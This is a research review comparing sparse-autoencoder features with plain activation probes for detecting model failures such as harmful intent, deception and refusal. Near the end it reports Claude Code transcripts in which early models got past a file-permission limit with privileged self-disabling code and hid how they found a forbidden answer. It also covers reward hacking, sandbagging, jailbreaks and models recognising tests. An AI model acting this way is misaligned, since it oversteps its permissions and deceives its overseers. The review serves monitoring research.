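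One cause of missed cases is absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature carries the same information. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a feature that fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own feature whose direction included a "starts with S" component. Removing the "short" feature impaired the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers had already taken that component out of the feature's direction. The model therefore still had the information that "short" starts with S, even though the general feature for S did not fire.

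The SAE's loss function rewards this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions d₁ and d₂, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The word "short" has the activation vector d₁ + d₂. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs both, at an activation of 1 each, so the activity penalty in the loss of Templeton and colleagues is

λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

If the "short" feature has the combined direction d₁ + d₂ instead, whose length is √2, it can reconstruct the word without the general feature. The penalty is then

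λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

The reconstruction is equally good and the loss is lower. The general feature still activates on all other S words, so its usual examples would not reveal the gap. In a small artificial experiment by Chanin and colleagues, a general concept was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE's general feature did not activate when the specific concept was present, so it missed 5 of every 25 cases of the general concept, a recall of 80%.

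Absorption does more damage when the mix of inputs changes. For example, a hypothetical feature for harmful requests might fire on all of them except those about nerve agents, which have their own absorbing feature.

| | Constructed prompts | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| About nerve agents | 50 | 400 |
| Caught by the general feature | 950 | 600 |
| Recall of the general feature | 95% | 60% |

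A plain probe that had found the general direction d₁ would catch all the harmful requests. The vector for an ordinary harmful request is d₁ and the vector for one about nerve agents is d₁ + d₂, and both have a dot product of 1 with d₁. The sparse probe could match this by adding the nerve-agent feature, but its builders might never select that feature. If both features have an activation of 1 when they fire and neither fires on harmless requests, the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts is 0.95 for the general feature and 0.05 for the nerve-agent feature. Among thousands of features, one with a difference of 0.05 could easily rank too low to be selected.

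Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B, with more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. No SAE feature matched the plain probes at recognizing first letters. The researchers measured absorption only for spelling, so it is not known how often a feature for deception or harmful intent misses cases because of it.

A related problem, splitting, is easier to repair. One SAE had separate features for words beginning with lowercase "l" and words beginning with uppercase "L". A probe with k = 1 misses one group, but k = 2 can cover both. If a concept has split into dozens of features, however, a probe with a small k will miss some cases.

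### Information that never reaches the features

Some information may be missing from the features altogether. Smith and colleagues tested this by training a probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original vector x. The probe could use everything the SAE had kept, with no limit on the number of features. The table shows how far its AUROC fell below that of a plain probe on x.

| SAE | Ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
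|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After more training on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If the plain probe scores 0.999, a loss of 0.048 lowers the score to about 0.951, which means that a harmless request outranks a harmful one in about 5% of pairs instead of about 0.1%. Almost none of this loss shows up on the ordinary test. A plausible reason is that many cues agree on familiar data, so a probe can make up for a lost signal with other cues that survived the reconstruction, but some of those cues stop working when the data change.

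Bricken and colleagues tried to add back what the SAE had lost by training a classifier on the residual x − x̂ and giving its predictions to the feature classifier as extra inputs. This closed the gap where features alone had done worse than raw activations. Surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as the features. This may be because the penalty on activity makes every feature's activation slightly too small, which leaves a trace of each active feature in the residual. A signature could also use the residual, but part of its score would then come from numbers without labels.

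Sparse probes failed to find a short combination of features for harmful intent, and information loss doesn't explain the failure. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of three causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, since it depends partly on the values of the people who label the requests. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all. It may represent spurious cues as cleanly as the true signal, in which case restricting the probe to a few features wouldn't tend to exclude them.

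### What the comparison says about SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that such experiments don't measure how good an SAE is. He argued that even if an SAE perfectly divided a model's activations into understandable concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalize better than a plain probe. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, the result counts against interpretability more broadly, not against SAEs in particular.

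A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh described ways that even a perfect SAE could lose to a plain probe. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task, and some concepts may not be represented there as simple directions. Other concepts may be made up of too many basic concepts for a small k to cover. In both cases, a plain probe can still combine many weak signals. Someone replied that using a single layer does favor plain probes somewhat, but doubted that it makes much difference.

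Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind experiment and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, replied to Marks that his view of SAEs did not rest on this experiment alone. Other practical applications had also failed, researchers had found problems such as absorption, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. He argued that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a result slightly below the plain probe's, but a clear gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not captured the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs are poor.

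Marks is right that a sparse probe's score mixes the quality of the SAE with the effect of using few features, but two of the results avoid this problem and show real defects in current SAEs. The probe on reconstructed activations had no limit on the number of features, and a perfect SAE would have lost nothing in the reconstruction. In *SynthSAEBench* every concept had a known direction, so a perfect SAE would have matched the plain probes.

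The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to detect a failure, because a perfect SAE that doesn't improve detection is no more useful to them than a flawed one. Marks accepts one kind of probing experiment as a fair test of interpretability, in which people keep or discard features based on what they understand the features to represent. The sparse probes in these comparisons used features ranked by statistics alone.

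## Does reading or testing the features help to choose the ones that transfer?

Researchers can also choose features for what they mean or for how they affect the model's output. Choosing by meaning has brought small gains in some tests and one large gain in detecting deception. The main evidence for choosing by effect comes from a study in which the chosen features predicted the model's refusals much better than a plain probe did. The study did not score the features on whether the request was harmful.

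### Pruning features by their labels

Kantamneni and colleagues tried choosing features by their meaning on three of the shifted datasets where sparse probes had done badly. For each task, they started with a sparse probe that used eight features and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a label for each feature. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the labels by relevance to the task, and was told to rank a feature lower if it looked spurious given how the test data would differ. They then retrained the probe on only the top-ranked features.

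Using only the top feature instead of all eight raised the AUROC by 0.024 on finding "living room" in a sentence and by 0.052 on deciding whether a passage answers a question. It seems to have lowered the AUROC on the third task, recognizing politicians among historical figures. The main text calls the change of 0.077 an increase, but it also concludes that the task needs all eight features, and the appendix counts it as a failure.

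These gains recovered little of the loss. Reading the labels better would not have helped in the living-room case. o1 had already ranked the correctly labeled living-room feature first, but that feature does not detect the French phrase.

o1's ranking was only partly reliable. For the living-room task, o1 put a feature for scientific experiments and laboratory equipment last, as most people would. On the French sentences, that feature had an AUROC of 0.648, the highest of the eight. o1's order for the other seven agreed fairly well with their French scores (a rank correlation of 0.75), but including the laboratory feature lowered the correlation to 0.17. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that either the label is poor or the test set has a quirk that the feature picks up.

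Automatic labels can also be wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone who pruned by label would have discarded it.

### Finding confounds in the data

Reading features has been more useful for finding faults in the training data. Smith and colleagues looked for the features that best separated harmful requests in HarmBench from harmless ones in Alpaca, and one of the best responded to question marks. The harmful requests were all instructions, whereas Alpaca also contained questions, so a probe trained on this data could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign of harmlessness. The team removed such differences before training its final probes, and this helped the plain probe as much as the sparse ones. Because cues like this are in the text, the features used to find them don't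 have to come from the model that the detector will monitor.

Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem using only plain probes, without reading through the data. Kantamneni and colleagues have shown that a plain probe can reveal such cues too. In a dataset of human-written and AI-written text, they found a feature with an AUROC of 0.82 that fired mostly on periods and other punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a period and the human-written ones in a space. They then ran a plain probe for the same task over more than 2.5 million tokens of general text, and the tokens with the highest scores were also mostly punctuation. Smith and colleagues accept that this method would probably have worked for them.

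Features still have a practical advantage. A plain probe adds all its cues into one score, so its top examples may show only the strongest cue, whereas features show several cues separately. But the automatic labels help less than the examples. The punctuation feature was labelled "statistical or numerical data and measurements", so the researchers had to look at where it fired.

A feature can also expose wrong labels in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that fires on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with a standard grammar dataset were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. A plain probe also exposed the wrong labels. But on the sentences that were mislabelled according to the vote, the single feature was right more often than a sparse probe with 128 features, which was right more often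 than the plain probe. A detector with one feature cannot easily fit the labelling errors. Its accuracy over all the sentences was about the same as the others', so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

### Asking a language model which directions should generalize

Yoo and Skapars got a much larger gain from choosing by meaning, though they used principal components instead of SAE features. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on the Roleplaying dataset, which has 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses after the ambiguous ones are removed. They averaged the layer 15 activations over each response and kept the 100 components along which these averages varied most. Each component is a direction, so a response's value along it can be positive or negative.

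A component helps on a new dataset only if its weight from Roleplaying is also right for that dataset. Suppose deceptive answers score high on some component in Roleplaying because they contain denials, while in the new dataset the honest answers contain them. The component separates the classes in both datasets, but its weight has the wrong sign in the second. This may explain why the probe did worse than chance on Sandbagging when Yoo and Skapars chose the components that best separated deceptive from honest responses in that dataset but took the weights from Roleplaying.

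To find out how well a good choice could do, they used a greedy search:

1. For each of the 100 components, train a probe on Roleplaying with that component alone and measure its AUROC on the target dataset. Keep the best component.
2. Try adding each remaining component to the ones already chosen, retrain on Roleplaying, and keep the addition that raises the target AUROC most.
3. Stop when no addition raises it by more than 0.001.

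The search needs target labels because it compares AUROCs on the target dataset at every step. Yoo and Skapars ran it on four fifths of the target data and tested the result on the remaining fifth, so the search can't succeed just by memorizing the test examples. The resulting upper bound is approximate because a greedy search can miss a better combination.

The practical method chooses components using ratings from GPT-5 mini instead of target labels. For each component, GPT-5 mini received the eight Roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described what the examples in each group had in common and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception in other data. The instructions asked for low ratings for components that reflected surface cues or task-specific phrasing. No component got more than 6. Yoo and Skapars ran the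 rating twice and kept the 19 components that got a 6 both times.

| AUROC of a probe trained on Roleplaying | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by GPT-5 mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Greedy search with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The reader's choice of features closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on Insider Trading Report and 25% on Sandbagging. The third target, Insider Trading Confirm, was uninformative because the ordinary probe already did well there.

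The 19 chosen components did much better than the 19 with the highest variance on both harder targets, and they beat the remaining 81 on all three targets. This suggests that the ratings were informative. Random sets of 19 would be a better control, since they would show how much of the gain comes from just using fewer directions.

The descriptions give some idea of what transferred. Component 62, which contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, scored 6, and the greedy search chose it for both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging. Component 9 contrasts language about medical leave with language about project status. Its score of 3 seems right, but the search chose it for the same two targets. In all, five components were useful for more than one target, and three of these were among GPT-5 mini's 19. Five components picked at random would include at least three of the 19 only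 about 5% of the time, so the agreement is suggestive but not strong.

Many of the highly rated directions concern denial and evasion, which are natural ways to deceive a manager who asks about a trade but are less useful for deliberately answering test questions badly. That could be why the gain on Sandbagging was small. The study covers one model and one source dataset, and it didn't test whether the components influence what the model writes. It also didn't apply the method to SAE features, where a reader would have to rate thousands of candidates instead of 100.

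### Removing irrelevant features, or just deleting words

The examples so far choose features to keep. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHIFT, a method that removes features instead. It is meant for cases where an unwanted cue predicts the label perfectly in the training data, so the labels alone can't show whether a classifier should learn the cue or the intended property.

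SHIFT combines effect with meaning. It first finds the features that matter most to the classifier, using the change that would result from setting each feature's activation a to zero:

effect = m(x, with a set to 0) − m(x)

Here m is a measure of the output, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Rerunning the model once per feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from the gradient of m, which measures how fast m changes with the activation a. If a is 3 and the gradient is −0.4, removing the feature changes m by about −0.4 × (0 − 3) = 1.2. The probability of the correct label would fall to about 30% of its previous value, so the classifier relies heavily on this feature. Because the gradient can change as a changes, they average it over ten points between the two activations.

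A person then inspects the most influential features and judges whether each is relevant to the task. Those judged irrelevant are ablated, and the classifier can be retrained without them.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. They trained a probe on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post that re-examined the experiment, this probe was 63% accurate on balanced test data. SHIFT with retraining raised its accuracy to 93%, matching a probe trained on balanced data.

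The post then reports a simpler method that needs no SAE, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs." from the biased training data. A probe trained on the remaining text was 93.7% accurate. The comparison slightly favors word deletion, because this probe used layer 1 and the original probe used layer 4. At layer 4, word deletion gave 86.5%, compared with 88.5% for SHIFT without retraining.

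The post also found that much of SHIFT's success came from features that respond to particular words. Of the 55 features removed in the original experiment, 10 came from the embedding, the stage before the model has processed any context.

| Features removed, no retraining | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
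| The other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |

SHIFT worked on this task, but the task couldn't show whether it can remove anything more abstract than a set of words. Deleting words would have been enough to fix the GPT-2 audit too, since its confound was a single word. Word deletion would not help much with a cue such as defensiveness, which a writer can express in many ways. If SHIFT worked on the biographies because it amounted to deleting words, it might fail on such cues as well. However, removing the 45 later features also raised accuracy well above 63%, which is some evidence that SHIFT can remove more than words.

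Inspecting influential features, as SHIFT does, can also reveal a confound that nobody had suspected, whereas researchers must already know what the confound is to delete the right words. The accuracy figures don't measure this advantage. The post suggests using SHIFT to improve a probe for strategic deception, which would be a better test because deception is harder to reduce to a list of words.

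### Features that control refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied how the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests. They chose features mainly for their effect.

They began with the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. In each layer, they took the ten features whose directions were most similar to it. From these, they used the gradient method to find the 20 that most affected whether the model's answer began with "I", as in "I cannot help with that". They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. They called the features common to all seven categories (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) "refusal features". They called the rest "harm features" and took them to represent particular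 kinds of harm.

Multiplying the harm features' activations by a negative number reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to a much larger random set of features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This is consistent with harm features responding to the content of the request and activating refusal features, which then lead the model to refuse.

The study also shows why activations and labels are both poor guides to a feature's effect. One of its baselines chose the features whose activation differed most between harmful and harmless requests, much as someone building a signature would. Intervening on these features in Gemma cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 62.2% to 23.2%, while intervening on the features chosen by Yeo and colleagues cut it only to 60.1%. Many of the features with the largest activation differences had little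 to do with refusal but a great deal to do with writing coherent text. Labels can mislead too. One of Llama's refusal features is labelled "references to advertising and promotional content", and a person pruning by label would surely discard it. Choosing features by their measured effect can also go wrong. Without the restriction to features near the refusal direction, the gradient method often chose features about creativity or programming syntax, because it measured effects only on the first word of the answer.

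Yeo and colleagues then trained two kinds of probe to separate openly harmful requests from harmless ones. One was a plain probe and the other used only the refusal features. They tested both on new openly harmful requests and on jailbreaks, which were harmful requests reworded to look innocent. They included only jailbreaks that had made the model comply. The probe that used refusal features had an average score of 0.86 in Gemma and 0.75 in Llama, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for the plain probe.

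These scores depend on an unusual choice of label. The study counts a probe as correct on a successful jailbreak if it classifies the request as *harmless*. The reasoning is that the model didn't refuse, so a probe that tracks refusal should not fire. If we read the scores as accuracies, we can convert them into the share of requests that each probe flagged as harmful:

| Model | Probe | Openly harmful requests flagged | Successful jailbreaks flagged |
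|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Plain probe | 85% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features | 88% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain probe | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal features | 83% | 34% |

The plain probe on Llama flagged nearly every jailbreak, and the study counted almost all of these flags as errors. Those flags would be correct for a detector of harmful requests, which would reverse the result. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, counted a request as harmful even if a jailbreak worked.

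The refusal features were better than the plain probe at predicting whether the model would refuse, which is a useful result. But the probe had little chance to learn to distinguish refusal from harm, because its training data contained only open requests, where the two mostly go together. The features also had an advantage because Yeo and colleagues had selected them for their effect on refusal. A fairer baseline would be a plain probe trained on requests the model refused and requests it complied with, including some jailbreaks. Another would be the refusal direction, which needs no SAE and which the researchers had already computed to select the features.

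Neither probe is enough on its own to detect *compliance* with a harmful request. The refusal features have low activity both when a jailbreak succeeds and when the request is harmless. A signature could require that harm features are active and refusal features are not. This might work in Llama, where successful jailbreaks reduced the refusal features' activity by 40% and the harm features' activity by only 10%, compared with openly harmful versions of the same requests. In Gemma the reductions were 73% and 49%, so the two signals are harder to separate.

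### Does a detector need features that cause the failure?

A feature can detect failures without causing them, as the failed ablation in the GPT-2 audit illustrates. It might respond to the same circumstances that cause the failure, or it might be a consequence of the failure. For example, a feature that activates whenever a model has just contradicted itself could detect contradictions very well, even though removing it would not prevent any.

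Causal features can also be poor detectors. A feature may be necessary for a failure but also active in nearly every successful answer, like the features for coherent text that Yeo and colleagues' baseline picked up. Ablating such a feature would change the failure rate, but monitoring it would produce constant false alarms.

The argument for using causal features is that they should still detect a failure on new inputs. A correlation between a word and a failure can disappear when the data change. If a feature is part of how the model produces the failure, the connection is in the model's weights, which don't change with the prompt. For example, successful jailbreaks are worded very differently from open requests, but the refusal features still dropped when the model complied, as one would expect if refusals depend on them.

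How much this helps depends on the kind of causal link. If removing a feature prevents the failure, inputs that cause the failure should tend to activate the feature, which is a reason to expect good recall. If activating the feature produces the failure, the model should tend to fail on inputs that activate it, which is a reason to expect good precision. An experiment that shows one of these effects doesn't establish the other.

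A feature that causes failures can still have lower recall in real use than on constructed prompts if the model can fail in several ways. Suppose removing the feature would prevent 80% of failures on constructed prompts but only 30% in real use, where most failures have other causes. If the feature is active in exactly the failures that depend on it, its recall falls from 80% to 30%, although it still causes the failures it detects.

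The size of an intervention also affects what it shows. Yeo and colleagues multiplied activations by −3 in Gemma, which reverses each feature's contribution and triples its strength instead of only removing it. This shows that the features can control refusal, but it is weaker evidence that refusal depends on them at their natural strength, which is what a monitor would observe.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked more generally at the gap between what activates a feature and what the feature does. They point out that automatic labels are based only on the texts that activate a feature, so a label by itself is no evidence of how the feature affects the output. Using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, they reproduced the finding that increasing a feature's activation can steer the model. But the results were sensitive to the layer, the strength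 of the intervention and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses. Their results mean that intervening on the features in a failure signature, using only the prompts that were used to find them, does not establish a causal link that will hold elsewhere. Researchers would have to repeat the intervention on differently worded prompts, at several strengths close to the feature's natural range, and check that the effect on the failure stays the same.

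## What happens when a detector built on constructed data meets real inputs?

Only a few studies have trained a detector on constructed data and then tested it on data from elsewhere. The most thoroughly tested detectors look for something in the text, such as a phone number or a medical emergency. There is much less evidence on detectors for failures of the model itself.

### What changes between constructed and real data

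Suppose researchers want to detect when a model hides its mistakes from users. They have a second model write a thousand short conversations in which an assistant follows an instruction either to admit an error or to hide it. They run these conversations through the monitored model and train a detector on its activations. In real use, the topics, lengths and styles will be different. People will write the requests, the monitored model will write its own replies, and nobody will have told it to hide anything.

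Each of these changes can break a detector for a different reason. A new topic or style removes the words the detector relied on. A change of author can break it because a model reading about a concealed error may not be in the same state as a model concealing one. An instruction to misbehave leaves its own trace in the activations, which is absent when the model misbehaves unprompted, and Kumar's probes probably learned to detect that trace.

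The last problem affects only failures that researchers have to provoke. GPT-2 small failed on "the keys" without being told to fail, and models fall into repetitive loops on their own.

### Personal information in messages to Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) is the most direct comparison of SAE features with raw activations on production data. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove personal information from messages to its AI agent before processing them further. The detector had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese. This tests how well features work on real data, but it does not test a failure signature, because a message that contains a phone number is not a failure of the model.

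Real messages were too sensitive to train on, so a language model wrote all the training data, and Goodfire built the detectors without access to Rakuten's production data. Each message goes through Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the agent only to supply activations. An SAE converts the layer 12 activations into 32,768 features, and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) uses them to classify each token.

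Goodfire compared this detector with four others trained on the same data. One applied XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, to the raw activations. Two were attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token; one used raw activations and the other used SAE features. The last was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task.

The first test set resembled the training data. The second added machine-written examples that imitated the format of production messages and the frequency of each kind of personal information in them. The third consisted of real messages. An item such as an address counted as an exact match if the detector marked precisely the right tokens, and as a partial match if it marked at least half of them as any kind of personal information.

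The random forest on SAE features had higher recall than all the probes on raw activations, and it lost considerably less between synthetic and real messages. It equalled DeBERTa on exact matches but did worse on partial ones. Partial matching is closer to measuring whether a detector found the item at all, and DeBERTa, which uses no interpretable features, did best on it.

This result conflicts with most of the comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, and Goodfire offers possible reasons. The shift to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in those studies. The SAE was also relatively small, with 8 features for each number in the activation vector, while earlier studies mostly used 32. Larger SAEs tend to split concepts into more pieces. The task was to classify tokens, not whole prompts. Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't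 officially support. On test data similar to the training data, SAE features did better than raw activations in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English alone.

The choice of classifier may also explain some of the advantage. A decision tree tests one number at a time, so it suits SAE features better than raw activations, as does taking the maximum over tokens. Goodfire also tried logistic regression on the raw activations and found that XGBoost did better, but does not say on which data. The attention probes, which can learn any direction, held up better than XGBoost on real messages. But the attention probe on SAE features did worse than the random forest on the same features, so the features can't explain the whole advantage.

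Goodfire sells interpretability work to businesses and uses this study in its marketing, and the authors work for Goodfire and its customer, Rakuten. They report, against their interest, that DeBERTa did as well as the SAE detector or better, but they do not say how many real messages they tested or who labelled them. Rakuten deployed the SAE detector, which Goodfire recommends over DeBERTa mainly on the grounds that a company can add new detectors to the same activations at little cost.

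Topic, format and author changed together, so we can't tell from the study which change hurt the detector's performance most. The middle test set could have helped separate the effect of format from the effects of the other two, but it also included ordinary synthetic examples, and Goodfire did not analyse it for this purpose.

### Features on Anthropic's transcripts

Anthropic has used SAE features to look for something much closer to model failures in transcripts from the training and internal use of its models. It has published examples of what it found, but no recall or false-positive rate.

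*Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that used features to search transcripts from training. The features were chosen for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating on the task. The pipeline sampled transcripts, flagged those with activations at the 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered them for worrying behavior. This is a sensible way to find cases worth reading, but the number of flags does not measure how often the model misbehaves, because a percentile threshold flags roughly the same share of transcripts whether misbehavior is common or absent. The flagged cases also do not show how many others the features missed.

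Some of the examples resemble the problem with "the keys". *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, describes a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It activated on words like "dishonest" while the model was proposing to empty files instead of deleting them. The feature may represent guilt, but a search for such words might have flagged the same text in this transcript.

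Anthropic also examined two transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code, in which early versions of the model covered up what they had done. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it added code to a configuration file. The code was designed to run with greater privileges and then disable itself. Features for malware, strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the relevant points.

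In the other case, the model was told not to read the records that contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer anyway. The model submitted that answer without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search query, which suggests the query was an honest mistake. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion became active only after the answer appeared.

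The timing in the second transcript is encouraging, because the features distinguished an accident from what followed. But the deception was also visible in the text of both transcripts. One described the model's plan as "sneaky", and the other included open reasoning about how precise the answer could look. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that the features indicated the models knew their actions were deceptive even where the text was ambiguous, but ambiguous text can't provide an independent label for checking that interpretation.

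Explaining a transcript that somebody has already found is also much easier than finding it among a million others. According to the system card, Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. A signature with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million transcripts, which would contain perhaps one clear cover-up.

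According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, researchers usually find a transcript with worrying behavior and identify the important features in it, which they can then use as probes on other transcripts. The notes call studying transcripts this way "unwieldy" because even a short one can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

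The notes propose training an SAE on the average of all activations in one turn of a conversation. In one example, an assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concern digits and arithmetic, whereas the most active feature of the averaged SAE concerns wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model preferred the averaged SAE's features as a description of the turn in 77% of comparisons. However, those features were less useful for identifying the right turn from ten, with 74% correct against 95% for the ordinary SAE's features. Neither test measures how well the features detect wrong answers.

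A signature may also stop working when developers train the model further. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. It also found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behavior and how much its activity changed. These experiments tested causal effects, not detection, but they suggest researchers should retest a signature on every new version of a model.

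### A probe for recognizing tests

The same system card contains a small comparison between a plain probe built on constructed prompts and another way of reading activations. Both were used to detect evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters for safety because a model might behave better when it thinks it's in a test, though the awareness itself isn't a failure.

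Anthropic built a probe by generating pairs of prompts that described the same situation, with and without a statement such as "this is a test", and taking the difference in average activations between the two kinds. The probe was noisy on simulated conversations designed to test the model's conduct, from which Anthropic had removed scenarios that mentioned testing. It correlated only weakly with the judgments of an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words.

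The most obvious explanation for the weak correlation is the change from prompts in which the model is told it is being tested to prompts in which it has to infer this. But the verbalizer can also produce false statements, so the correlation does not establish which method was wrong.

The verbalizer's results differed between constructed and real inputs. In the simulated conversations, 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, in either the text or the verbalizer's descriptions. In 465 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, the figure was about 0.3%, or 7 turns out of 2,700. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar difference for another method that puts activations into words. That method indicated awareness on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and on less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. These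 differences are in the expected direction, but recall can't be calculated from these rates because nobody can observe what a model believes about its situation.

### High-stakes conversations

Better measurements exist for plain probes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes detect a property of the situation, which the model may handle well.

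GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 8,000 examples. When the team asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. They therefore had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations first, then write messages about them in different languages, lengths, tones and styles. They also used a classifier based on word counts to find and remove examples whose stakes could be guessed from words like "minor".

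The six test datasets came from other sources and included conversations between people and an AI assistant, medical records, dialogues between doctors and patients, and posts about mental health. A language model had written one of them. GPT-4o labelled all six and discarded ambiguous cases, and people checked samples of its labels. McKenzie and colleagues call the data real-world, but most of it was not written to the model they monitored, and one dataset contains prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

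The best probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on these datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes and the probe's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, 1,000,000 conversations would produce about 4,300 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, so about 30% of the flags would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter that needs little compute and passes cases to a monitor that needs more.

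A reasonable estimate is that training on constructed data lowered AUROC by several hundredths. With constructed training data, the mean AUROC on Gemma 3 27B was 0.913. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for the same concept and model directly on four of the six test datasets and reached 0.981 on held-out parts of them. The comparison is inexact because the two studies used slightly different probes and test sets.

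McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic data with one language, length, tone or type of message and tested them on another. Accuracy hardly changed, so these tests did not predict the loss on data from new sources, where both topic and author were different. Adding only 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probes significantly, and with more examples they outperformed the best language model. Those examples contain both the new topics and the new authors' habits, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

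The probe also still relied on some telltale words from its training data, which the filter for such words had evidently missed. In hand-written tests, it flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency" exit, but stopped flagging it when that word was removed. Calling a serious injury a "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score.

### When the reply itself is the failure

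Two of the three concepts in Checkervarty's study are properties of the model's reply, namely whether following it could injure someone and whether it does what the user asked. The instruction-following tests include replies that refuse without good reason, contradict a document the user supplied, or embellish a text. These tests are the closest these studies come to measuring how a plain probe performs on failures.

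Four language models wrote training conversations, and Checkervarty tested the probes on adapted public datasets. For the instruction concept, each request came with one reply that followed it and one that didn't. Two language models had to agree with the intended label, and Checkervarty reports hand-checking 30% to 40% of the labels for harmful replies and instructions. The test data are therefore labelled carefully, but the failures are still constructed.

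When the models that wrote the training data were given only the concept's definition, probes for instruction-following reached a mean AUROC of 0.71 with 590 examples. Probes trained directly on the test datasets reached 0.98, so the activations contained the necessary information, but the probes trained on synthetic examples did not learn to find it.

About 11 generated examples of one kind of failure, such as unjustified refusals, were enough to get half of the possible improvement in detecting that kind. But training on one kind did little to improve detection of the others. Checkervarty measured this by training a probe on one kind of conversation and testing it on the others, within generated data and again within data from the adapted datasets.

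| Target of the probe | AUROC on other kinds, generated data | AUROC on other kinds, adapted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A detector for failures to follow instructions needs examples of every kind of failure it is supposed to catch. Unjustified refusals and embellished texts are both such failures, but a probe that recognizes one may be nearly useless for detecting the other.

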